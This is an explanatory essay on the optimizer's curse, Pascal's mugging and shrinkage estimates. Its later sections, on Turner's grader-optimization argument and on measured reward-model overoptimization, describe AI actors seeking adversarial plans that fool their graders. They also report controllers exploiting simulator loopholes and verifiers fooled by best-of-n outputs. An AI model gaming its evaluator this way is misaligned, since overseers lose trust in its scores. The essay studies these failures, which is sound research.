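We can now apply shrinkage to the agent with one ordinary plan, certain to yield 90 units, and 10,000 long shots that would each yield a billion if they succeeded. The agent's errors multiply the true probabilities instead of adding to them, so we have to apply the formula to the logarithms of the probabilities, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

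In the original version, every long shot is worth exactly 1. An agent that knows they are all equally good sets *α* to zero and ignores the differences between its estimates. It doesn't need to know their common value in advance, because it can work that out to within a few per cent from the average of 10,000 logarithms. This shrinkage completely removes the error, because all the long shots then score about 1 and the agent takes the 90 units.

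Suppose instead that some long shots are better than others. Their payoffs are still a billion, but their true probabilities vary around one in a billion with a standard deviation of 1 on the same logarithmic scale, so a few are hundreds or thousands of times likelier to succeed than the typical one. The estimates now reflect both real differences and errors, so their standard deviation rises to √2. The highest of 10,000 estimates will be about 3.86 × √2 = 5.46 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 290,000 units.

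Since the errors and the real differences are the same size, *α* is one half. The average long shot under this prior is worth about 14 units, because a few good ones raise the average well above the typical value of 1. Weighting the estimate and the prior average equally on a logarithmic scale means taking the square root of their product, so the corrected expected utility is √(290,000 × 14), or about 2,000.

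The correction cuts the long shot's estimated value by a factor of more than 100, but the result is still more than 20 times the value of the ordinary plan. The long shot has about a two-in-a-million chance of success. About 250 other long shots also score above 90 after correction. None would have won without a search, because a long shot picked blindly from the list is worth only 14.

The outcome depends on how much the long shots really differ, as the table shows.

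| Spread of true values (standard deviation, log<sub>10</sub>) | *α* | Highest raw estimate | Same estimate after correction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 1 | ordinary plan |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 21,000 | 12 | ordinary plan |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 52,000 | 85 | ordinary plan, narrowly |
| 1 | 0.50 | 290,000 | 2,000 | long shot |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 9 million | 400,000 | long shot |

An agent that accepts the corrected figure of 2,000 is no longer mistaken about the facts, but it is still fanatical. It gives up a certain 90 units for a plan that will fail 499,999 times in 500,000, because the plan has the higher expected utility.

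### Pascal plans for his own mistakes

In Russell's dialogue, Pascal hopes for more than this. Just after he loses his wallet, his friend Arnauld advises him to decide now how he will treat his own estimates if he meets another mugger the next day.

In Arnauld's first, simple model, half of all muggers have a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of being honest and half have a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance. Pascal cannot tell which is which and guesses at random, so the average chance is about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> whatever he guesses. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate, then promises just enough happy days to make the offer look worth 1.5 days, in exchange for a wallet worth one day.

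If Pascal guesses high, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> days. At the true average chance, that promise is worth 0.75 days, so he should refuse. If he guesses low, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> days, worth about 7,500, so he should accept. Pascal finds it bizarre that he should deal only with muggers who seem especially untrustworthy to him. Arnauld explains that a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

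Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld agrees, but replies that in real life Pascal's impressions carry some information, and Pascal may misjudge how much. The model also gives little protection because it only halves a high estimate, so an offer that looks worth 100 days is still worth 50 after the adjustment.

Arnauld's second model is meant to protect Pascal from better offers, and it has the same structure as the example with 10,000 long shots. It uses log odds, which for very small probabilities are nearly equal to the logarithm of the probability. Pascal's prior has a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2, so he is about 95% confident that the true figure lies between 10<sup>−20</sup> and 10<sup>−12</sup>. The errors in his estimates have a standard deviation of 3. In Russell's draft of August 2022, if Pascal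 meets a mugger and estimates the chance that he is honest at 10<sup>−12</sup>, Arnauld tells him to divide that estimate by 225. An offer that looks worth 100 days would then be worth less than half a day, so Pascal would keep his wallet.

The draft's factor of 225 appears to be a slip. The weight on the estimate is *α* = 4/(4 + 9) = 4/13. The estimate is four orders of magnitude above the prior mean, so the corrected distribution has a median of −16 + 4 × 4/13 = −14.77 in base-10 logarithms. Its variance is 4 × 9/13 = 36/13, or 2.77. Expected utility depends on the mean probability. For a distribution that is normal in base-10 logarithms, the logarithm of the mean exceeds the median logarithm by half the variance times ln 10, here 3.19. The corrected probability is therefore 10<sup>−11.58</sup>, or 2.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, so Pascal should multiply his estimate by 2.6 instead of dividing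 it by 225. The draft's figure results from using 13/36 for the variance instead of 36/13, and the same substitution accounts for the two other factors it reports.

| Pascal's estimate | Adjustment in the draft | Recalculated adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−10</sup> | divide by about 5,000 | divide by about 9 |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | divide by 225 | multiply by 2.6 |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> | multiply by about 1,500 | multiply by about 900,000 |

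Shrinkage raises Pascal's estimate of 10<sup>−12</sup> because it is below the average chance under his prior, which is about 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Only estimates above that average come down. The average is some 40,000 times the middle value because the prior includes a few muggers who are much more likely than the rest to be honest. The increase is surprising because, with errors of this size, Pascal's estimates for a mugger of any given honesty would average more than ten billion times the true chance. But Pascal does not know the mugger's honesty and has only his estimate and his prior to go on.

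With the calculation corrected, the offer that looked worth 100 days is worth about 260, and Pascal should accept it. Russell's general conclusion still stands, because the adjustment is always finite and a large enough promise will overcome it. But the draft's example of a mugging that Pascal could safely refuse does not work, and the model protects him less than Arnauld believed. Pascal would need a prior that made fairly honest muggers rarer to justify refusing the hundredfold offer.

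### Promises that count for less as they grow

Karnofsky uses such a prior. GiveWell had met donors who compared charities by multiplying rough guesses and argued that preventing human extinction must be the best cause, because any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else. Some of these donors discounted their figures for possible mistakes, but Karnofsky thought the discounts were far too small.

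He sets up the problem with the formula for shrinkage, using calculations by Dario Amodei. Suppose that experience gives someone a normal prior for the value of their actions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then tells them that an action is worth *X*, but the error in that estimate also has a standard deviation of *X*. The corrected value is *X*/(*X*<sup>2</sup> + 1), which is 0.5 when *X* is 1, about 0.1 when *X* is 10, and about 0.001 when *X* is 1,000. The corrected value falls as *X* rises above 1, so a mugger who promises more than that makes his offer less attractive.

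A donor who assumes a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless still values the action at 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as *X* grows. Karnofsky's correction defeats the mugger because it gets stricter as the claim gets more extravagant. In the example above, a raw estimate of 290,000 units shrank to about 2,000. Under Karnofsky's prior, with a standard deviation of one unit and an error as large as the estimate, it would shrink to about three millionths of a unit.

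The conclusion rests on two assumptions, one about the prior and one about the error. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* concentrates on the prior. Under a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10<sup>22</sup> times less probable than one at the mean, so the prior practically rules out extraordinary results before anyone looks at the evidence. The post argues that nobody has good grounds for such confidence.

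The same post gives a simple example in which Karnofsky's reasoning works. An invention is worthless with a probability of 0.4999, worth 1 with a probability of 0.5, and worth 100 with a probability of 0.0001. An analysis gives the true value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the result is 100, that value becomes roughly four times as probable, but the invention's expected value is still only about 0.54, of which 0.5 comes from the possibility that it is worth 1 and 0.04 from the possibility that it is worth 100.

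If the spectacular outcome were worth 10,000 and kept the same probability, it would contribute 4, and the expected value would be about 4.5. Shrinkage protects the agent only when the prior probability of a payoff falls faster than the payoff grows. Penalties for complexity had the same difficulty. A normal prior falls fast enough, but an agent needs a reason to adopt one besides wanting to avoid long shots. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, made a similar objection in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He accepted that estimates need adjusting but denied that either a normal or a log-normal prior was right for the mugger. Karnofsky replied that he found such priors more reasonable in these cases than Ord did.

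Karnofsky's result depends as much on his assumption about the error as on the prior. If the prior and the error are both log-normal, and the error is still as large as the claim but on the logarithmic scale, the corrected value never exceeds about 2.2 times that of a typical action, however much the mugger promises. If the error instead stays the same size while the claim grows, a large enough claim always outweighs the alternative. With *α* at one half, as in the earlier example, an estimate a hundred times higher leads to a corrected value ten times higher.

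It is reasonable to assume that the error grows with the claim when the claim comes from a mugger, because he can name any number he likes and Pascal learns almost nothing from it. The assumption is less reasonable for the planning agent. In the example with 10,000 long shots, the agent knows that each pays a billion, and its doubts about the probability don't depend on the size of the payoff. Karnofsky's argument gives a good reason to disregard a payoff that somebody has made up, but it doesn't extend to every plan with a small chance of a large payoff.

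### When the argument for a tiny probability may be wrong

So far the error has been in the estimate, while the agent has understood how such errors arise. It could also be wrong about that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this possibility in safety reports on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. If a report concludes that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, this is only the chance of disaster on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is:

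P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, so the report's one in a billion hardly matters. If the disaster did occur, it would almost certainly be because the argument was flawed.

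One in a thousand is a realistic or even optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, which put the risk from one type of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. They corrected for this and calculated an even lower risk, so the flaw was harmless, but readers could not have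 detected it from the report's one-in-a-billion precision.

Smaller figures are even less informative. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist involved in assessing the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a chance below 10<sup>−40</sup> that it would produce a disastrous black hole. The chance of a mistake in any such assessment is higher than that.

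For an agent choosing among long shots, this kind of doubt has the opposite effect to shrinkage. In the original example, each long shot has a one-in-a-billion chance of success and an expected value of 1 unit. If the agent thinks its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that a long shot would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the overall chance of success rises to about one in a million. The long shot's expected value is then about 1,000, which beats the ordinary plan's certain 90. The ordinary plan wins only if the chance of success under a wrong model is below about 9 in 100,000, and the agent has hardly any basis for estimating that chance.

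GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* gives a related rule of thumb, that assigning a probability below one in a million to a debatable claim is usually a sign of extreme confidence. An agent that refused to go below one in a million, out of modesty about its own model, would value all 10,000 long shots at 1,000 each and would gamble on one of them.

Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil because no one can prove it safe. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal gives the mugger much the same answer. By the same reasoning, doubt about the model should raise the agent's estimate of a long shot's chance of success only if there is some reason to think this plan, and not its rivals, would benefit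 if the model were wrong.

Karnofsky also objected to a remark by Ord and colleagues that even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, the one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million. To Karnofsky, this looked like the donors' habit of applying a fixed discount and calling it conservative. Ord replied that the reasoning was consistent with Bayes' rule, only with a different prior. Ord seems to have the stronger argument on colliders, because the stakes there are enormous but fixed, so a larger claim cannot overwhelm a fixed discount. Karnofsky's warning applies where the size of the payoff is itself in doubt.

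### Where the prior comes from

All these corrections require a prior, and Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, doubts that anyone usually has one. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he agrees that Smith and Winkler's method may be excellent for an organisation with long records of its predictions and results. But few charities have measured their results rigorously, and many of the causes that interest donors are too new to have a record. If asked for the chance that someone will copy a human brain into a computer in his lifetime, he might say 1 in 10,000, change his mind to 1 in 100, and compromise on 1 in 1,000. This number would enter a calculation in the same way as the odds of a coin toss, though there is almost no evidence for it.

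Chris Smith borrows David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. He thinks Bayesian remedies for the optimizer's curse often do this, because they turn the question of which project is best into the question of how good projects are in general. Karnofsky concedes much of this. He says a formal correction is rarely feasible and prefers to rely on intuition, which he thinks draws on more experience than he could write down. Chris Smith replies that anyone who really had a prior in their head could draw its curve and do the calculation, so he considers Karnofsky's approach sensible judgement rather than Bayesian adjustment.

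The choice of prior makes a large difference even in an artificial example. As titotal points out, an evaluator sees only estimates, and their spread reflects both real differences and errors. Suppose the agent's 10,000 estimates have a standard deviation of √2. If its errors have a standard deviation of 1, the real differences do too, and the best-looking long shot is worth about 2,000. If its errors have a standard deviation of 1.25, the real differences must be smaller, and the same long shot is worth about 39. The agent would see the same estimates in both cases, but it should choose the long shot in the first and the ordinary plan in the second. Errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution would change the answer again, and a thorough search may also turn up the plans that the prior overrates.

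In practice, evaluators make partial corrections. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse. But it multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes later in life comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. This allows for one source of error in one programme, but not for the fact that GiveWell picked that programme from a long list. Titotal is not sure that careful scrutiny of each candidate makes up for this.

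Chris Smith suggests looking at a decision through several different models and favouring projects whose results one can observe, though he offers no formula of his own. Karnofsky also gives more weight to conclusions that unrelated lines of analysis support, and Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same estimate. People who disagree about priors can all accept this advice, because a fresh estimate exposes an error that made a project look better, even if nobody knows how common such errors are.

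In the original example, where every long shot is worth 1, about 250 of the 10,000 look better than the ordinary plan. If the agent estimates those 250 again from scratch, only about six will pass a second time, and after a third round there is about a 15% chance that any are left. This works only if the new errors are independent of the old ones, which they won't be if the agent repeats a calculation with the same mistaken assumption.

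When the long shots really differ, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking one has about a 74% chance of passing a second test. So the agent will usually confirm that the plan is worth far more than 90 units and then carry it out, even though it is almost certain to fail.

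## A planner that seeks high grades from a plan evaluator

The decision analyst's errors arise by chance, and a search through many projects selects the largest ones. A planner that understands how its plans will be scored can design a plan to exploit a weakness in the scoring. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) examines this danger through an imaginary AI whose designers want it to make as many diamonds as possible. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had introduced the example earlier that year in an essay with Garrett Baker.

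### An actor and a grader

The AI has an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that scores each plan by predicting how many diamonds it would produce. This seems to split the designers' work into two manageable tasks, building a grader that scores plans accurately and training the actor to find plans with high scores.

Turner objects that if the training succeeds, the actor wants high scores and not diamonds. For any plan *p*, we can write the grader's score as:

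score(*p*) = diamonds(*p*) + error(*p*)

The actor gains equally from raising either term. At first, making more diamonds may be the easiest way to raise the score. But there are physical limits to how many diamonds anyone can make, and the error may have no such limit, so an actor that searches well enough will probably gain more from the error eventually. It will then look for *adversarial inputs*, plans that the grader wrongly scores highly.

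Turner calls this arrangement *grader optimization*. The term applies only when the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor tries to increase, so an agent can use scores without being a grader-optimizer. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, because he wants a good day out. He would become one if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

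### Fooling a calculation

Grader optimization differs from tampering with a reward signal. A robot that breaks into the computer that records its rewards and enters a large number changes something in the world. The diamond AI's grader may be only a calculation inside the AI, and the actor does not change it. Turner gives the example of a grader that calculates how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so nobody can bribe or drug him, but he would still rate some plans higher than they deserve.

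Researchers already had a remedy for tampering. They have the agent judge each possible future by its reward device's present standard, rather than predict what the device will show in that future. A future in which somebody has rigged the device then scores badly, because by the present standard it contains few diamonds. The remedy doesn't help with adversarial inputs, since the actor is looking for futures that score too high by the present standard.

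Turner and Baker went through several possible graders and described a weakness in each.

| How the grader works | How a plan could get a score it does not deserve |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities think for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds the plan would make | A long sequence of actions impairs their judgement, so they stop early and write down a huge number |
| A model predicts the state of the world in 100 years, and a formula counts the diamonds | The diamonds last only until the count, or the plan exploits a mistake in the model or the formula |
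| The AI applies its own learned concept of a diamond to the predicted outcome | The plan produces objects that trigger the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

Wei Dai, a commenter on the first essay, said that in the first job he would spend 4,999 of the 5,000 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still doubted that he could assess a plan safely, he would return an error message without looking at it. Turner replied that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure would fail. Dai's precaution would surely make the evaluators harder to fool, but they would still have to judge correctly when they were ready to look at a plan.

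The argument doesn't cover every grader. For example, no plan can fool a grader that gives a point for sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and nothing for any other plan. After Evan Hubinger and another correspondent raised this kind of exception, Turner limited the claim to cases in which the planner must choose a plan that the designers could not have specified themselves, which are also the cases in which a planner is most useful to them.

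### Errors that a search can aim at

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent with ten options at each step has 10,000 possible four-step plans, the same as the number of long shots in the running example, and 10<sup>20</sup> possible twenty-step plans. In that example, an error of nine standard deviations would make a one-in-a-billion chance look like a certainty. Only about one estimate in 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> is that far off, but estimates of 10<sup>20</sup> plans would include about 11 such errors.

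Blind search would take an enormous amount of computing to find one of those 11. An actor that knows where the grader goes wrong can start from the flaw and work back to a plan that triggers it, much as a student who knows that an examiner counts keywords can fill an essay with them. The size of the error then depends on how bad the grader's worst flaw is and how well the actor understands it, not on how many plans the actor has scored.

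Shrinkage is a weak defence against such a search because it relies on assumptions about the prior and the size of the errors. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a search over a very wide space will tend to find any large flaw in these assumptions. In the version of the running example where the long shots really differ, their true values and the agent's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 long shots involve something the agent understands badly. Its errors about these have a standard deviation of 3, but it corrects every estimate as if the standard deviation of its errors were 1.

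The best-looking of those 100 plans will typically have a raw estimate of about 85 million units, which the agent shrinks to about 35,000. The right correction would have shrunk it to 67, less than the 90 units that the ordinary plan guarantees. The best of the other 9,900 long shots scores only about 2,000 after correction, so a mistake about 1% of the plans determines which plan the agent chooses. The 100 plans were on the list by chance, but an actor that wanted high scores and had noticed the mistake would propose only plans of this kind.

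### Why long shots are easy to overrate

Turner's argument is about undeserved scores in general, and most of the examples don't involve tiny probabilities. Long shots are a special case, plans whose scores are easy to inflate and hard to check.

A plan with a 90% chance of producing 100 diamonds has an expected yield of 90. Overestimating the probability can raise that figure only to 100, because no probability can exceed 1. If a plan has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, the same kind of mistake can multiply its score by up to a trillion. Raising the estimate from 10<sup>−12</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup> makes the score a thousand times higher, yet a million trials would almost certainly all fail under either probability. The actor can also exaggerate the size of the payoff, and nobody will have seen a payoff that large before.

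However, making the grader more robust would not stop the actor from choosing a long shot that the grader scores correctly, because such a plan is not an adversarial input.

### Two schoolchildren

To explain the difference between wanting diamonds and wanting high grades, Turner imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can change what he cares about, making him either *evaluation-child*, who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, or *value-child*, who cares about working hard and behaving well.

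At first the two act alike. Value-child keeps working throughout, but evaluation-child realises that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and, without noticing it, rates plans more highly when they keep him near the teacher. He works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Once he is much cleverer, he finds that the mother he imagines would award him ten million points, instead of the usual eight or nine, if he drew certain symbols on a blackboard and tilted his head at a certain angle.

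The story is meant to show that a child who wants good evaluations of his behaviour is very different from a child who wants to behave well, even if nobody can tell them apart at first. It gives no reason to think anyone could produce the second child, value-child, because it assumes that the mother gets him.

Some readers doubted that a mind like value-child's was possible, so Turner described the child's first day at school in detail. His friends start talking about a video game. He foresees that the conversation will distract him later in his maths class, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He weighs his options as he goes, but he never tries to find the plan he would rate most highly.

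In another of Turner's comparisons, two people are obsessed with diamonds, but one prefers pink stones and the other white. If both became vastly more intelligent, both would presumably make diamonds. An AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making would not, although its goal might sound about as similar to theirs as theirs do to each other.

### An agent that would rather not be fooled

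Considering one more plan is harmless only if the agent can tell which plan is better, because then it can ignore a new plan that is no better than the rest. In the original running example, each extra long shot made a wrong choice more likely.

Turner argues that an agent that cared about diamonds would avoid dwelling on plans designed to deceive it, because it could predict that doing so would lead to fewer diamonds. It would spend its time on better ways of making them instead. It might still overrate a plan by accident, but it would have no reason to look for plans it would overrate. On this view, maximizing over all possible plans is a mistake by the agent's own standards, and a sensible agent would leave many possible plans unsearched.

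Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, stated this idea more formally. Suppose an agent wants to maximize some ideal measure of value, *U*, and has an evaluator that estimates *U* imperfectly. The agent uses the evaluator to score the following plan: score a vast number of plans and carry out whichever scores highest. A good evaluator will account for its own errors and predict that the search would find a plan with a high score but a low *U*. It will therefore give the search itself a low score, and the agent will do something else.

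The agent with 10,000 long shots could reason in the same way. If it knows that each is worth 1, it can predict that following its highest estimate will get it 1 unit and that skipping the search will get it 90. If the long shots differ as much as its errors do, it will predict that the search would find a plan worth about 2,000, so it will search. Reflection therefore protects the agent from its overestimates, but not from a long shot that really has the highest expected utility. Reflection also works only if the agent knows about its own errors. An agent that didn't know about the 100 plans it understood badly would approve the search and choose one of them.

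Turner also objects that grader optimization sets one part of the system against another. The actor puts effort into tricking the grader, which then has to work to avoid being tricked. Turner compares this to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. A later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

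### Whether a capable planner can avoid wide search

One commenter thought planning too useful to give up. People will build systems that generate several plans and choose the best, or systems will learn to do this on their own. Nobody has an equally powerful substitute that is known to be safe. The commenter thought the closest thing to a solution was a very similar planner whose measure of value gives it no incentive to take power from people.

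Turner answered that he was criticizing only agents that plan for the sake of the grade, not planning in general. He also admitted that he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, since value-child would be dangerous too if he had bad values. Much of the objection remains, because a designer who accepts Turner's advice still needs a planner and has to decide how widely it should search.

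Dai argued that an AI that maximizes over plans should win a fair contest against one that holds back. Turner thought the maximizer would lose, because it has to waste effort defending its evaluations against its own search. Dai then asked whether an agent that closes off part of the search isn't still maximizing over the rest. Turner replied that he usually considers at most three plans, and that the outcome depends mostly on the habits of thought that suggest them. Which AI would win presumably depends on the task. In chess, the rules define success exactly, so there is little for a wider search to exploit. The effort of defending an evaluation matters more when success is hard to define.

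Dai also doubted that avoiding deliberate self-deception is enough, because people regularly fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies. Turner pointed out that in most of these cases someone else is trying to manipulate the victim. Dai answered that many religions and ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI as capable as a society might have to do as much thinking as a society does, and would then come across as many dangerous ideas.

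Turner partly agreed, saying he now thought dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed. He maintained that this didn't affect his original point that a grader-optimizer searches for them. Another reader, tailcalled, had suggested that value-child might read about neurosurgery, decide it could make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed this could happen and would be the same kind of overestimate. The distinction between finding an error and seeking it is sound, but its practical value depends on how common such errors are among the plans an agent would consider anyway, and neither Dai nor Turner had a way to measure that.

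Dai's last example was charitable funders, who receive many proposals, some written to exploit their judgement. The funders try to improve their evaluations, and nobody tells them that the process is doomed. In Turner's view, they have to try because the world already contains people who want their money, and anyone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to add more. Turner's point is a good reason to prefer an honest actor if one is available. The example also shows that imperfect graders can be useful against applicants who are about as clever as they are, at least when rejecting a proposal does little harm.

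### Where the few plans come from

Rohin Shah, who wrote the most detailed response to Turner's second essay, was not reassured by an agent that considers only two or three plans. Those plans are presumably not random, so the danger may come from the process that produced them.

In the running example, an agent that picks three of the 10,000 long shots at random and compares them with the ordinary plan has about a 7% chance of choosing wrongly. If an earlier process has already picked out the three that look best, the agent will almost certainly choose wrongly, even though it compares the same number of plans.

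Shah went through four ways of producing a short list.

- The agent might consider only plans similar to ones that people or AIs have already tried. Shah thought this would make it meaningfully safer for a while, but people will eventually want new plans.
- It might draw from a safe subset of plans, in which case someone has to explain what that subset is and why the agent would keep to it.
- Its values might guide which plans it thinks of, which again raises the problem of how it got the right values.
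- The plans might not be strongly selected for anything, but then the agent is probably not very capable.

Turner's main reply was that Shah's argument about selection was too abstract, and that it matters how a particular agent comes to think of a plan. Unlike an actor that wants high scores, an agent that wants diamonds chooses its next line of thought partly by whether it expects that to lead to diamonds. This might keep it from seriously considering many deceptive plans. But it also places Turner's agent in the third of Shah's groups, so how well the defence works depends on how good the agent's values are.

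### Wrong values and fooled graders

Shah's broader objection was that wrong values can do as much harm as a fooled grader. He asked why the mother wouldn't end up with an "almost-value-child", who enjoys challenges that require hard work and therefore takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. The diamond AI might similarly learn the wrong values. Its trainers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI, which would then learn to value such pictures. Or it might come to value pretty, transparent rocks and fill the universe with quartz.

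According to Turner, values don't have to be perfect. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both will probably do well at school. Values only have to guide the agent well in the situations it meets, and the agent will try to avoid situations where they would guide it badly. A grader, by contrast, has to be right about every plan the actor might find, because a single badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result.

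Shah was worried about values aimed at the wrong thing, and never claimed that values must be perfect. An agent with such values would use all its intelligence to pursue them. It would not regard valuing quartz as an error, so reflecting on its mistakes would not help. Turner's pupils show that small differences in emphasis can be harmless, but valuing quartz is not a small difference, and Shah seems right that the same training could produce either.

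Some commenters defended Turner by arguing that a grader-optimizer poses more difficulties, because its designers also have to train it successfully, and even if they do, they get an actor that has an incentive to fool the grader. Shah replied that the size of the difficulties matters more than their number. He also thought that both designs would need careful oversight during training, because trainers have to notice when an agent is learning to value the wrong thing. The story of the two schoolchildren can't settle this, because it compares a flawed grader with values that the mother has instilled correctly.

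They also disagreed about how good a grader can be. Shah said a grader can have flaws as long as the actor can't exploit them. Another comment suggested letting the grader examine all the reasoning behind a plan and the actor's whole training history. For example, if a plan involved making a particular DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond, the grader could find out what the sequence was for. It could also reject any plan that would make the actor much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

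Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. He thought the usual advantage of checking a plan over devising one disappears when the actor designs its plans to mislead the checker. He also doubted that accepting any plan with a good enough score, or sampling from the better ones, would help. His percentages are personal judgements, and nobody in the discussion had demonstrated Shah's sufficiently robust grader, though it remains a possibility.

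## Planners tested against learned models and learned scores

Turner and Shah could only guess how well a grader would withstand a planner that searches for the grader's errors. Researchers can measure this in a simulator, or on problems with known answers. They let a planner search briefly, then for longer, and each time compare the chosen plan's estimated value with its true result. If the search is picking out errors, the estimate keeps improving while the true result gets worse.

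### Early results from a video game, school mathematics and chatbots

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a program to play a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps, about a minute. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained neural networks on them to predict what would happen next and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned simulation. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

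The simulation drew each next moment from a range of possibilities, and a temperature setting controlled how much those possibilities varied. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the simulation | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
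| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play lasts 210 steps on average, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. Adding randomness to the simulation made loopholes harder to exploit, but too much made the simulation too hard to learn from. The lowest temperature is a weak example of exploitation because the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it could get a perfect score without finding a flaw.

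*AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper, still retells the experiment as a case of an agent doing what its designers asked for instead of what they wanted. Many newer systems search a learned model again before each action, so every decision is another chance to find an error in the model.

Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used a simpler kind of search, now called *best-of-n*, which draws *n* candidates from a fixed source, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates were a language model's solutions to a school mathematics problem, and the scores came from a grader trained to recognise solutions that reach the right answer. With a 6-billion-parameter grader, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues blame "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", in a passage quoted in the blog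 post *Goodhart's Law Example*.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of best-of-n finding a solution that fools the grader depends on how rare such solutions are and how many candidates are drawn. If one solution in 1,000 fools the grader, 100 candidates have about a 10% chance of including one, and 10,000 candidates are almost certain to.

The problem persists with newer models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n on the same collection of mathematics problems with a more recent language model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

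Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as optimization continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" grader in place of people. They trained a second grader, the proxy, on the gold grader's judgements, then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score. As they optimized harder, the gold score first rose and then fell.

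They measured the amount of optimization by *KL divergence*, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another, in units called nats. Here the two distributions are the model's answers before and after optimization. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 3.6 nats for 100 candidates and 8.2 for 10,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) follows the curve:

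gold score = *d* (*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on. The score peaks at *d* = e<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>, and further optimization makes the answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve, including the decline, fits methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate grader.

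### Longer searches through a learned model

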